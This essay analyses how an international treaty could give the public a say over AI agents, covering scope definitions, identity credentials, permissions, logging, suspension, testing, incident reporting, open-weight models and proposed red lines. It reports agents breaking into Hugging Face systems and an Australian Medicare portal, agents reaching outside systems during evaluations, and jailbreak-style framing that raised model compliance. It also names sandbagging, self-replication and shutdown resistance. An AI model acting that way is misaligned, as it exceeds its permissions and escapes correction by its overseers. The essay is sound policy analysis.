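# How international agreements could give the public a say over AI agents

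## AI agents, and who decides about them now

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or machines, with little step-by-step human direction, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* reports that popular agents already book appointments, make purchases, and write and run programs. Much of this work happens online, so an agent running in one country can affect people and computer systems in another. Some governments, legislators and campaigners want states to agree on common rules. For now there are national laws, company policies and a growing number of proposals, including calls for a UN convention, but there is no treaty in force that sets the conditions under which agents may run, bars them from particular powers and gives the public a say in both decisions.

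### One agent and what it can reach

Suppose the owner of a small plumbing firm gives an AI system access to the firm's email account, a payment card and permission to run code on the office computer, and tells it in one sentence to pay any overdue bills. The system finds the invoices in the inbox, then writes and runs a short program to compare them with the bank records. It finds four unpaid bills, pays them with the card and emails the suppliers, without the owner approving any of these steps.

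The same model (the trained software that reads the text and chooses what to do next) can do more or less depending on its set-up. Without the card, the system can only draft a list of payments for the owner to make. If the card has a €500 limit, the agent cannot spend more than €500 by mistake. An office computer with no internet connection keeps the agent's program away from other people's machines. But if the inbox holds an old message with the password to a supplier's ordering system, the agent can log in, because the password works for anyone who enters it, even though the supplier never agreed to deal with the agent.

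Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* also concludes from the security incidents of 2026 that an agent's risk depends on its credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of a right to enter), tools and network access as well as its model. The article cites Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who argues that a risk rating should cover the model as its users will deploy it. A more capable model can do more with the same credentials and tools, and it may get past a barrier that would have stopped a weaker one.

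Someone writing rules for the plumbing firm's agent could set conditions or limit powers. A condition is a requirement an agent must meet to run, such as having a named person who answers for it or a working means of suspending it. A power is something an agent is both able and permitted to do that affects others. Paying suppliers and sending email in the firm's name are powers, and using force would be one too. A barred power is one that an agreement forbids anyone to give to an agent. Campaigners often call this a "red line".

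A firm can meet a condition by doing something, such as appointing the responsible person, but it cannot give an agent a prohibited power, however good its practices are. Rules often combine powers and conditions. For example, the rule "An agent may move money, provided a human approves any sum above €1,000" grants a power and attaches a condition to it.

Limits on powers also have a gap, because they cover only what people grant to an agent. If an agent uses its abilities to get into a system without permission, a rule about what its owner may grant does not stop it in the act. Monitoring and suspension might, but they are conditions rather than limits on powers.

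### The developer decides, and often the developer alone knows

At present the company that builds a model makes most of these choices. It decides how to test the model, what an agent can reach during the test, when to release the model and which customers get the stronger version. OpenAI, for example, rates its own models against cybersecurity thresholds it calls High and Critical. OpenAI and Anthropic, another large American developer, run programmes that reserve advanced cyber capabilities for users whose identity they have checked. Biometric Update points out that each provider sets its own criteria for who qualifies as a trusted user and when to suspend access.

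Disclosures in July 2026 showed how this arrangement affects people outside the company. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI said that the models behind the attack were its own. Its notice that day said the incident had happened during a model evaluation and promised a technical report (OpenAI, 2026). An update on 29 July added that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check OpenAI's understanding of what had happened, and that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were working on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

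The technical report came out on 26 August. According to Axios' summary, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, and its agents had also reached other outside environments. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and nothing in the record suggests otherwise. But the warning signs arose in OpenAI's testing, so it was up to OpenAI to act on them, and Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it when OpenAI announced it publicly.

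The Australian case took much longer to become public. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme, after the portal had refused some of its requests. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the agent was taking part in a training exercise, in which OpenAI's models practised answering questions on public spending and health statistics in Australia.

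The company and the government agree that the agent did little harm. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that its models "took actions we did not intend", that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the information involved was aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites looked entirely normal. Biometric Update reports that a later government review found the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data.

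The dispute was over how late OpenAI reported the access. According to the Australian government, OpenAI learned of it in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. BOL News reports that the message went to a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The public heard on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to reporters in New York. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying it "took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". He also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. That question matters because a state that cannot detect an intrusion itself depends entirely on the developer to report it.

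Anthropic also disclosed incidents. Biometric Update reports that a configuration error gave Anthropic's AI systems internet access while they were under evaluation, and that they then reached third parties' systems.

Biometric Update reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI saw the Hugging Face breach as an unusually clear warning of how people could lose control of AI. The panel may be right, though the Medicare case did little damage by the Australian government's account. The more immediate issue for anyone drafting an agreement is that all the incidents happened during testing or training, before the systems reached customers. A rule that applied only from the day of release would not have covered them.

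### The home government can switch a model off

The government of the country where a developer is based has authority over that developer. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

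Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, after an outage of 18 days by Biometric Update's count. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and some of them regained it sooner because the government approved access for a group of US organisations on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies.

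The administration defended the order by saying it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of this concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how a flaw could be exploited. The company says that many weaker models identified the same flaws in its tests. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

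Anthropic had a commercial interest in all of these claims. The government's side consists only of a general statement of concern and a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, made when the controls ended, about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. An outsider cannot settle the dispute from this evidence. Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, but that this order did not meet that standard.

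*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also used its influence on OpenAI, which received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The settlement also drew Anthropic closer to Washington, because the company promised designated US government partners earlier pre-release access to its most advanced models, quicker warnings about jailbreaks and staff for joint research.

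Users outside the United States lost access to the models through one decision in Washington and regained it through another. Anthropic's account of the talks between those decisions mentions the US government and partners such as Amazon, but no foreign government or body representing users. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a cross-party network of legislators, complains more broadly that countries without major AI labs are putting AI into public services and critical infrastructure but have no say over how developers build or release it. The European Union is a partial exception because its AI Act places binding duties on developers, but most frontier developers are based in the United States and China.

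### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that accept it, which are called its parties. Governments first negotiate the text and then sign it. Signing shows that they approve the wording and intend to join, but it usually does not yet oblige them to carry out the treaty. Ratification is the formal act by which a state that has signed takes on that obligation, often after a vote in parliament. Most treaties start to bind their parties, or "enter into force", only after a set number of states have ratified them.

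Each party then has to put the treaty into effect domestically. A treaty's effect on AI agents depends almost entirely on this last step because international law does not bind companies directly, as Just Security explains. States enforce it against companies through their own legal systems.

Suppose Australia and the United States had both been parties to a treaty that required notice to an affected government within three days of discovering an incident like the Medicare one. The treaty would have obliged the United States to make its companies report, which would have taken a statute or regulation, but it would have placed no duty on OpenAI itself. With such a law in place, OpenAI's wait from August until 10 September would have broken American law. If the United States had no such law, Australia's complaint under the treaty would have been against the United States. If the United States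 had signed the treaty but never ratified it, Australia would have had no claim to notice under it.

Existing international law offers Australia only a little help. According to an article in Just Security, states "arguably" already have a duty to take care when they let people develop and deploy agents on their territory. But the article also acknowledges that state responsibility usually depends on whether the state could foresee the harm, and agents may act unpredictably. No central body enforces the duty either. A specific treaty rule on notice would avoid the argument about foreseeability, at least for the states that ratified it.

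### How much say is a say?

The public could enter this chain while governments negotiate, when parliaments vote on ratification, when they pass the national law, or later, when a body applies the rules to a new kind of agent. At any of these points, "having a say" can mean four different things. An official body might, for example, be about to decide whether agents may move money without a human's approval.

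The weakest way for a rule-making body to involve the public is to inform people by publishing what it plans or has done in time for them to react. If it consults them, it asks for their views before it decides but remains free to ignore the answers. A reasoned reply is stronger because the body must respond publicly to people's recommendations. It can still reject them, but it must explain which ones it rejects and why. The strongest form is a vote or veto, where the rule cannot take effect without people's consent or where they can block it.

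Information is the least of these, and the others depend on it, because people cannot vote on an incident they have never heard of. The public was poorly informed about the events of 2026. Australians learned of the Medicare breach fourteen weeks late. Anthropic told its customers about the June order on the day it came, but did not explain it more fully until 30 June. Nobody consulted them at any stage.

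On 23 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that democratic AI was incompatible with leaving the biggest choices to "labs in San Francisco alone", and that democratic processes and accountable governments must shape those decisions (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our principles* contains a similar commitment. The concession is real but vague, because "democratic process" could mean anything from an online consultation that changed nothing to a binding vote. ABC News also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week or so since their leaders called for a slower pace.

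The US government could turn Altman's words into obligations, but President Donald Trump told the UN the day before the Security Council meeting that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. At the meeting, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged governments to build up their own expertise and institutions and to limit cooperation to sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A treaty would not oblige the United States to regulate either company unless the country ratified it.

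## Defining the agents covered and the conditions they must meet

Before signing a treaty on AI agents, states have to agree which systems it covers. The definition must be narrower than the one in the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which includes spam filters as well as agents. Drafters could narrow it by the computing power used to train the model, what the model can do in tests, how independently the system works, or what its owner permits it to access.

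National law offers little agreed wording to copy. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions were in guidance and strategy documents, where the wording has little legal effect.

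### Four tests and two awkward cases

Two cases show how much the choice matters. In one, a company gives its bank login and network administrator password to a small, cheaply trained model. In the other, a frontier model runs on a machine with no internet connection, accounts or tools, and can only print text.

Regulators have often used computing power as a stand-in for danger. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations, and a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. California's law on frontier models also uses the higher figure. The test is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number before training ends. But it can cover a frontier model that has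 no access to a bank account and leave out a small model that has the password and could empty the account. A lower threshold would cover many more models without addressing the source of that danger, which is the agent's access to the account.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use tested capability in their own safety policies. Once a model reaches a set level, the company is supposed to apply stronger security and tighter controls on release. This criterion tracks the danger more closely. It would cover a cheap model that turned out to be good at hacking, and it covers the frontier model without tools, because a user can add them later. It again leaves out the small model, since software that already has the administrator's password does not need to be good at breaking in.

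Capability scores also depend on how testers set up the test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that frontier models have carried out multi-step attacks on their own in undefended practice networks, but could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target. A treaty would have to specify which of these results counts.

Autonomy is closer to what most people mean by an agent. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, uses the working definition "autonomous software entity that interprets goals, formulates intent, and executes actions". This excludes the frontier model, which executes nothing, and includes the small model if it makes transfers by itself. However, autonomy comes in degrees, and an owner can change it with one setting. If a clerk has to approve every transfer, the small model may no longer meet the definition,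 even if the clerk approves two hundred transfers a day without checking them.

Under a permissions test, whether the treaty covers a system depends on what its owner has allowed it to access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Drafters could use these four categories as a checklist. The treaty would cover the small model with its two passwords from the first day, but not the frontier model until it has tools. A system can gain access by accident, as happened when a configuration error gave Anthropic's systems internet access during an evaluation.

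A treaty would probably work better if it used both permissions and capability, because each handles cases the other gets wrong. An operator's duties would depend on what the agent is permitted to access, and a developer's on what the model can do. Regulators could still use computing power to help choose which models to test, and an agent's autonomy could affect how strict the operator's duties are. In the earlier example, the plumbing firm would be responsible for the agent's access to the payment card, and the developer for testing the model.

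### An identity, and someone to answer for it

The most basic condition is a verifiable identity. An agent would have to present a credential that other systems can check, showing which agent it is and whom it acts for. A supplier's ordering system could then tell a plumbing firm's agent from the plumber and refuse the agent.

Much of the international work on this takes place at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In a press release of 9 July 2026, the ITU announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, which prepares material for later standards. Biometric Update reports that 54 governments back it. The group feeds into Study Group 17, the ITU committee that writes security standards, whose work items on agentic AI rose from eight to 25 in a year. ITU's summary of the committee's June meeting lists 71 new items across all its subjects, including a common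 data model for agent identity and a report on security threats in OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents.

The group's terms of reference cover much of what a treaty would need. They include studies of how an agent can prove that someone has delegated authority to it, how payments by agents should work, and how to withdraw trust from an agent that misbehaves. The group will also examine whether X.509, the certificate standard that browsers use to check websites, can be adapted for agents. But the terms exclude "AI governance". The group could therefore specify how a credential shows that an agent may spend €500, but others would have to decide whether agents should spend money at all.

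Any member of the public from an ITU member country can join the group free of charge, but taking part means working in English on highly technical documents. The group's chair and vice-chair come from the technology companies Thales and Huawei. Poorer countries are well represented in the parent committee. According to Biometric Update, 29 of the 42 national delegations at its June meeting came from countries that borrow from the World Bank or are otherwise its clients.

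The focus group scheduled its first meeting in Paris for November 2026 and its second in Geneva for January 2027. The Next Web (2026) expects technical recommendations rather than binding rules, and warns that companies will have set their own de facto standards by then. A treaty could give the ITU's work legal force by requiring parties to apply it, though they would need a way to update the treaty's reference to the standards as these changed.

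Even a good credential can be leaked or stolen. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes a breach at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that exposed 1.5 million agent access tokens. A token works much like a password, so anyone who has one can make another program pose as the agent. An agent that breaks into a system has no reason to present its credential. Identity checks also reduce privacy, because deciding who may use advanced AI can mean collecting people's nationality, employer and professional qualifications.

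Naming a responsible person or firm would give people affected by an agent somebody to contact. The rule should require that whoever is named can stop the agent, or companies will name employees who have no power to do so. EU law already has a similar rule for developers. According to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, a non-EU company that places a model with systemic risk on the European market must appoint an authorised representative.

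Naming one responsible party may not be enough, though. The plumbing firm chose the agent's permissions, another company trained the model, and a third may have written an add-on that caused the mistake. Schwab and colleagues found that existing duties mostly fall on the firms that buy, deploy or host AI, and rarely on the model's developer. If the treaty names only the operator, the plumbing firm could be held responsible for a defect that only the developer could have found.

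### Permissions, records and the off switch

Under limited and revocable permissions, an agent would get only the access its task requires, for a set time, and the owner could withdraw it. The ITU's work on delegation could supply the technical form. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that controls can limit an agent's reach only if every action passes through them, and that they do not prevent abuse within the limit. A €500 cap on the plumbing firm's card would not stop the agent from paying a fake invoice for €400. If the agent used the supplier's password in the inbox, it would be acting outside the firm's controls.

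Permissions also change after the owner has set them. OpenClaw users can add "skills" from a public registry to which any community member can publish. Ruan reports that one attack involved 1,184 malicious skills, and that more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations in 82 countries were exposed to the public internet. An owner who granted sensible permissions in January could be running a very different agent in March, so the rule would have to cover later additions as well as the original set-up.

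The rule would require a log of what the agent did, what information it used and whose authority it acted on. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a chain that runs from the source data to the decision, the action and its effect, with a separate entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The ITU group also plans to study audit trails. The AAM/5C paper rates the agent's own record of its reasoning as strong evidence against error, but as no evidence against an adversary who controls the component that writes it. Investigators would also need a record that the operator cannot edit, such as the bank's list of payments or the log of the website the agent visited.

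A working means of suspension has to stop more than the model. Switching off the model does not cancel a payment, and a program that the agent wrote earlier may keep running. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI risks to critical infrastructure, notes that responders have to deal not only with the model but also with prompts, data sources, tool permissions and effects that spread between systems at machine speed. It also finds that response plans for AI incidents are still at an early stage, and that security teams often lack the expertise to use them. The rule should therefore require drills in which the operator shows that it can revoke the agent's credentials and find whatever the agent left behind.

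Suspension can also go too far. The June order to Anthropic ended in a shutdown for every customer. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that this raised alarm among foreign governments about relying on American AI. A hospital or power company that depends on an agent would need a fallback before anyone tested suspending that agent.

### Testing, reporting and paying for harm

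Governments discuss testing before release more than any other condition, but few have made it compulsory. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires developers to evaluate their models. In the United States, President Trump's executive order on frontier AI explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, according to the law firm Freshfields. A treaty that let governments block a model's release until it passed tests would contradict that policy, but one that only required developers to run tests and report the results might not.

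Tests can also mislead. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, and The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports that describing the same request as "research" raised the models' compliance rate from 17% to 42%. A developer that tested only one wording could have certified a model as much safer than it was.

Testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Schwab and colleagues report that, across ten evaluation runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. These cases and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents are a strong reason to apply the rules on permissions, logs and suspension from the first test, and to require secure containment during testing. Inspecting developers and checking their results comes later and belongs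 to the treaty's compliance system.

European law offers a model for fast incident reporting. Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes two EU laws with 24-hour deadlines, the Cyber Resilience Act for digital products and the Digital Operational Resilience Act for finance. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to notify regulators of an actively exploited vulnerability within a day. Under a similar deadline, starting when it learned of the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have had to report the incident sooner.

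But California's law might not have covered the incident. Its duties apply to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and an agent reading aggregate health statistics may qualify as neither. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. An agreement could fill both gaps by requiring a short notice for minor events and a full report for serious ones, though developers would still have to notice what their agents had done.

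Liability rules decide who pays when an agent causes harm, and compulsory insurance, as with cars, makes it more likely that whoever is liable can pay. Existing law may already help. Buchalter's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* (2026) calls the July break-ins a tipping point for the law and recalls how statutes such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act dealt with earlier cybercrime. But that Act is an awkward fit because its main offences require intentional or knowing conduct, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its agents did. A treaty could instead require parties to make operators or developers pay for certain harms without proof of intent.

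Insurance for AI agents is hard to price because a single flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. Premiums would also be a greater burden for a plumber than for a bank. And in a case like Medicare's, where the agent apparently caused no financial loss, there might be nothing to claim.

### The case for fewer duties

Eight conditions are a lot for a small company to meet. Biometric Update warns that broad requirements before release would burden smaller developers and delay legitimate security research. The think tank CEPA makes the security case more forcefully, arguing that sophisticated attackers will get capable models whatever the law says, so the important question is whether defenders can get them too. It quotes the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger as saying that the first steps in attacking and defending a network look exactly the same.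 A rule that restricts access to a model based on its skills will therefore keep it from defenders as well as attackers.

A group of cybersecurity leaders made a related complaint about the June order in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief. They described Mythos-class models as quite good but not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. If they are right, withholding one model deprives defenders of a useful tool while attackers turn to another. That is a good argument against long delays and broad restrictions on access, but a much weaker one against logs or incident reports, which do not stop defenders from using any model.

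Federico Fusco, an assistant professor of law in Riyadh, proposes a narrower approach in a paper of 16 November 2026, which Biometric Update summarises. He argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits a crime or has an incident to report, so rules that apply only after harm would come too late. But he rejects a general licensing system and would impose extra duties only where a model has serious cyber capability and there is foreseeable exposure, meaning roughly that somebody could predictably come to harm from it. The developer would then have to notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risk, and give different users different levels of access.

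Because both elements must be present, most small developers would have no extra obligations. The developer of a frontier model sealed off from the internet might also have none until it planned to connect or release the model. Fusco would have regulators reassess a model after an update or safeguard failure. He would also require outside evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and keep dangerous technical findings confidential.

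The framework is more persuasive as a rule for developers of strong cyber models than as the scope of a treaty on agents. The small model with the bank login has no serious cyber capability, so Fusco's extra duties would not apply to it. Companies and regulators could also end up arguing mainly about foreseeability. A company that had overlooked warning signs, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach, might say it had not foreseen the exposure. A treaty could combine his approach with a few basic conditions, such as a responsible person and a way to revoke access, for every agent with significant permissions.

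Confidential notice also hinders public participation. It keeps details of a flaw from attackers, but citizens would not learn that a developer had judged its own model dangerous enough to report. Regulators could immediately disclose that a notice was filed and when, then release the details after the developer had fixed the flaw.

### Models that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that someone still controls the model. When a developer releases a model openly, it publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download and run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. CEPS argues that the EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers, and that its exemption for open-source models ends once a model crosses the high-impact threshold. But the weights can enter the EU even if the developer has no presence there. According to CEPS, enforcement against DeepSeek, a Chinese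 developer, showed that an authorised representative makes little difference once people are sharing copies of the weights.

Each condition becomes harder to apply when a model runs on a computer its developer does not control. The user can run the model without giving it an identity or registering a responsible person, and can delete the logs. The developer cannot suspend the model and will not see the incidents the model causes, so it cannot report them. A victim may not know whom to sue.

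Tests of open models are also less reliable, because users can remove the safeguards that a tester checked. Tech Against Terrorism tested two open models whose safety training had been removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of its requests. A useful test of an open model would therefore measure what it can do without its safeguards. Those capabilities can be substantial. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cites an evaluation in which DeepSeek's R1 scored above 90% on questions about offensive hacking. The evaluation measured knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack, but R1 is now an old model.

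Open agent software raises a different issue from open weights. OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines with no central operator. If a user connects it to a model that a company hosts, the company can cut off access, but it can't do so if the user runs a downloaded copy.

Limits on an agent's permissions hold up best when its model is open, because other people grant many of those permissions. A bank or website can refuse an agent without a valid credential, whichever model it runs on. This does not stop an agent that breaks in, and it leaves much of the enforcement to banks and websites. Tech Against Terrorism favours action when platforms distribute models and when evaluators test them, rather than a ban on open models. A treaty taking this approach would focus mainly on the decision to release a very capable model, since that is the last point at which a developer or regulator can change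 the outcome.

### What a security exemption would leave out

Governments would probably want the treaty to exclude military and national security uses, as the EU's AI Act does for systems used exclusively for those purposes. An agent that helps choose targets, or one that an intelligence service sends into a foreign network, could then run without a disclosed identity, an outside test or any duty to report, even though its errors could kill people or start a conflict.

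Military and civilian systems often use the same model. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Global AI Industry Falls Short on Safety, Think Tank Warns* cites media reports that the US government used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, although the Pentagon has banned the company in a dispute over AI safety. If the exemption covered any model that an army uses, a developer could escape the treaty by signing a defence contract. If it covered only the armed forces' own use of the model, the developer would still have to test the model and report incidents during its training.

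The drafters would also have to settle who decides whether a use concerns national security. If parties could claim the exemption with as little explanation as Anthropic says it received in June, a party could remove an agent from the treaty without telling the other parties or its own citizens why.

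## Deciding which powers agents may not hold

Even an agent with a verified identity, full logs and a working off switch could be the wrong thing to put in charge of a nuclear missile or a criminal trial. A treaty could list the powers agents may not hold and require its parties to stop anyone on their territory from giving an agent those powers. No treaty in force contains such a list, but campaigners, scientists and UN officials have proposed parts of one. Their arguments suggest four tests for what belongs on it.

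### Four tests for a ban

The most familiar test for withholding a power is whether the harm it could cause can be undone. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, for example, but a missile strike is permanent. The test needs a threshold of seriousness, because sending an email is also irreversible, and banning every irreversible act would leave agents able to do very little.

Another test is whether any human could answer for the act. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, opposes letting machines decide who lives or dies partly because nobody can hold an object accountable. If a legislature responded by making commanders liable for whatever a weapon did, a court might punish a commander for an attack he had no chance to foresee or stop. A better test is whether some person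 had the time, information and authority to make the decision.

Drafters should also ask whether a power would let agents escape correction. If an agent can copy itself onto machines that nobody is watching, its owner cannot fix a mistake in its instructions, and regulators cannot apply a better rule to it later. This test deserves extra weight because drafters will get some of the other rules wrong.

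Some acts matter only because a person does them. A vote counts because a citizen cast it, and software that predicted the citizen's choice perfectly would still not have voted. If agents made far fewer mistakes than people, the case against giving them some dangerous powers would weaken, but the case against giving them a vote would not. Most people would extend this argument to a murder trial, but fewer would extend it to a parking fine.

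### Ban, approval or general conditions

The treaty could then put each power into one of three grades: barred, subject to approval, or allowed under general conditions. Nobody could give an agent a barred power, even under supervision. If a power were subject to approval, the agent could prepare an act, but a person would have to approve it before the agent carried it out. Under general conditions, the agent could act alone as long as its developer and operator met requirements such as testing, logging and suspension.

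The value of approval depends on how well the person giving it can judge the act. An officer with four minutes to judge a launch that software recommends adds little protection. Requiring approval, the middle grade, suits acts that are rare and slow enough for someone to check. If an agent has to act within a second, the choice is between a ban and general conditions.

By these tests, the strongest candidates for a ban are deciding to use nuclear weapons, choosing people to attack, resisting shutdown, breaking into systems without their owners' consent, owning property and voting. Agents would need approval to copy themselves to new machines, produce improved versions of themselves, test a client's computer defences or draft a court judgment. General conditions would be enough for paying small bills and most of the work of running a power grid. No government has adopted this classification,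 and there are serious objections to each entry.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The best-known demand for international bans is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

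More than 200 people signed at the launch, including ten Nobel Prize winners and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The organisers now count more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations as signatories. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed at the launch.

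The text they signed names no specific red lines. The organisers give examples separately and say the campaign does not endorse any of them. Several examples concern how people use any kind of AI, such as for mass surveillance, producing sexual images of children or manipulating large populations. The examples most relevant to agents' powers are nuclear command, lethal weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and systems that nobody can switch off.

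Chinese and Western scientists had been more specific a year earlier. In a 2024 statement from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, they called for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Transformer notes that many of the same people signed both documents, including Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The later campaign's examples do not include power-seeking or sandbagging. Its vaguer text suited a coalition of economists, former ministers and company staff, but left governments to draft the hardest parts.

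A ban on power-seeking, for example, would be hard to draft. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That definition could cover the plumbing firm's agent renting a faster computer to finish the accounts. The article suggests that self-replication is easier to define because a tester can identify the act of copying.

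The same article distinguishes bans on uses, which bind the people who deploy AI, from bans on behaviours, which developers must build into the system. For behaviours, it proposes that developers show with high confidence, before release, that a system will never do what is banned, but it says that developers of systems based on large language models "probably" cannot show this. If that is right, a ban on self-replication with that standard of proof would keep today's frontier models off the market until somebody found a new way to build them. The article accepts this consequence and compares the requirement to the safety case that a nuclear operator must make before starting a reactor.

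Governments that want limits may not want to go that far. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly for "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do" but said it was too late to call for a halt. His position is consistent only if developers can satisfy the limits by passing specified tests, a much lower standard than proof.

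By late November 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call demanded. On 21 September, 22 leaders endorsed a call for control of frontier models that asks for mandatory testing and a possible UN institution. But the call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among those who endorsed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that Türk had asked for agreed red lines earlier that month.

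On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). That would move the date to late 2027, and a risk management framework need not include any bans.

The campaign's plan was more modest than its demand. The organisers suggested that by the end of 2026 a General Assembly resolution could invite negotiations, or willing states could launch them through a joint ministerial statement. Even if governments had followed the plan exactly, treaty negotiations would only have been starting when the deadline passed.

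### Nuclear weapons and human targets

A ban on agents launching nuclear weapons is the easiest to justify, because the harm is permanent and a false alarm would leave little time to correct a machine. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and did not bind the other nuclear-armed states. Guterres repeated the principle to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

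The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* presents its nuclear example as something the United States and China have already agreed. However, the example also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", while the Call's summary of the 2024 agreement mentions only decisions to use nuclear weapons. A treaty that copied the example would commit both countries to more than they have publicly accepted.

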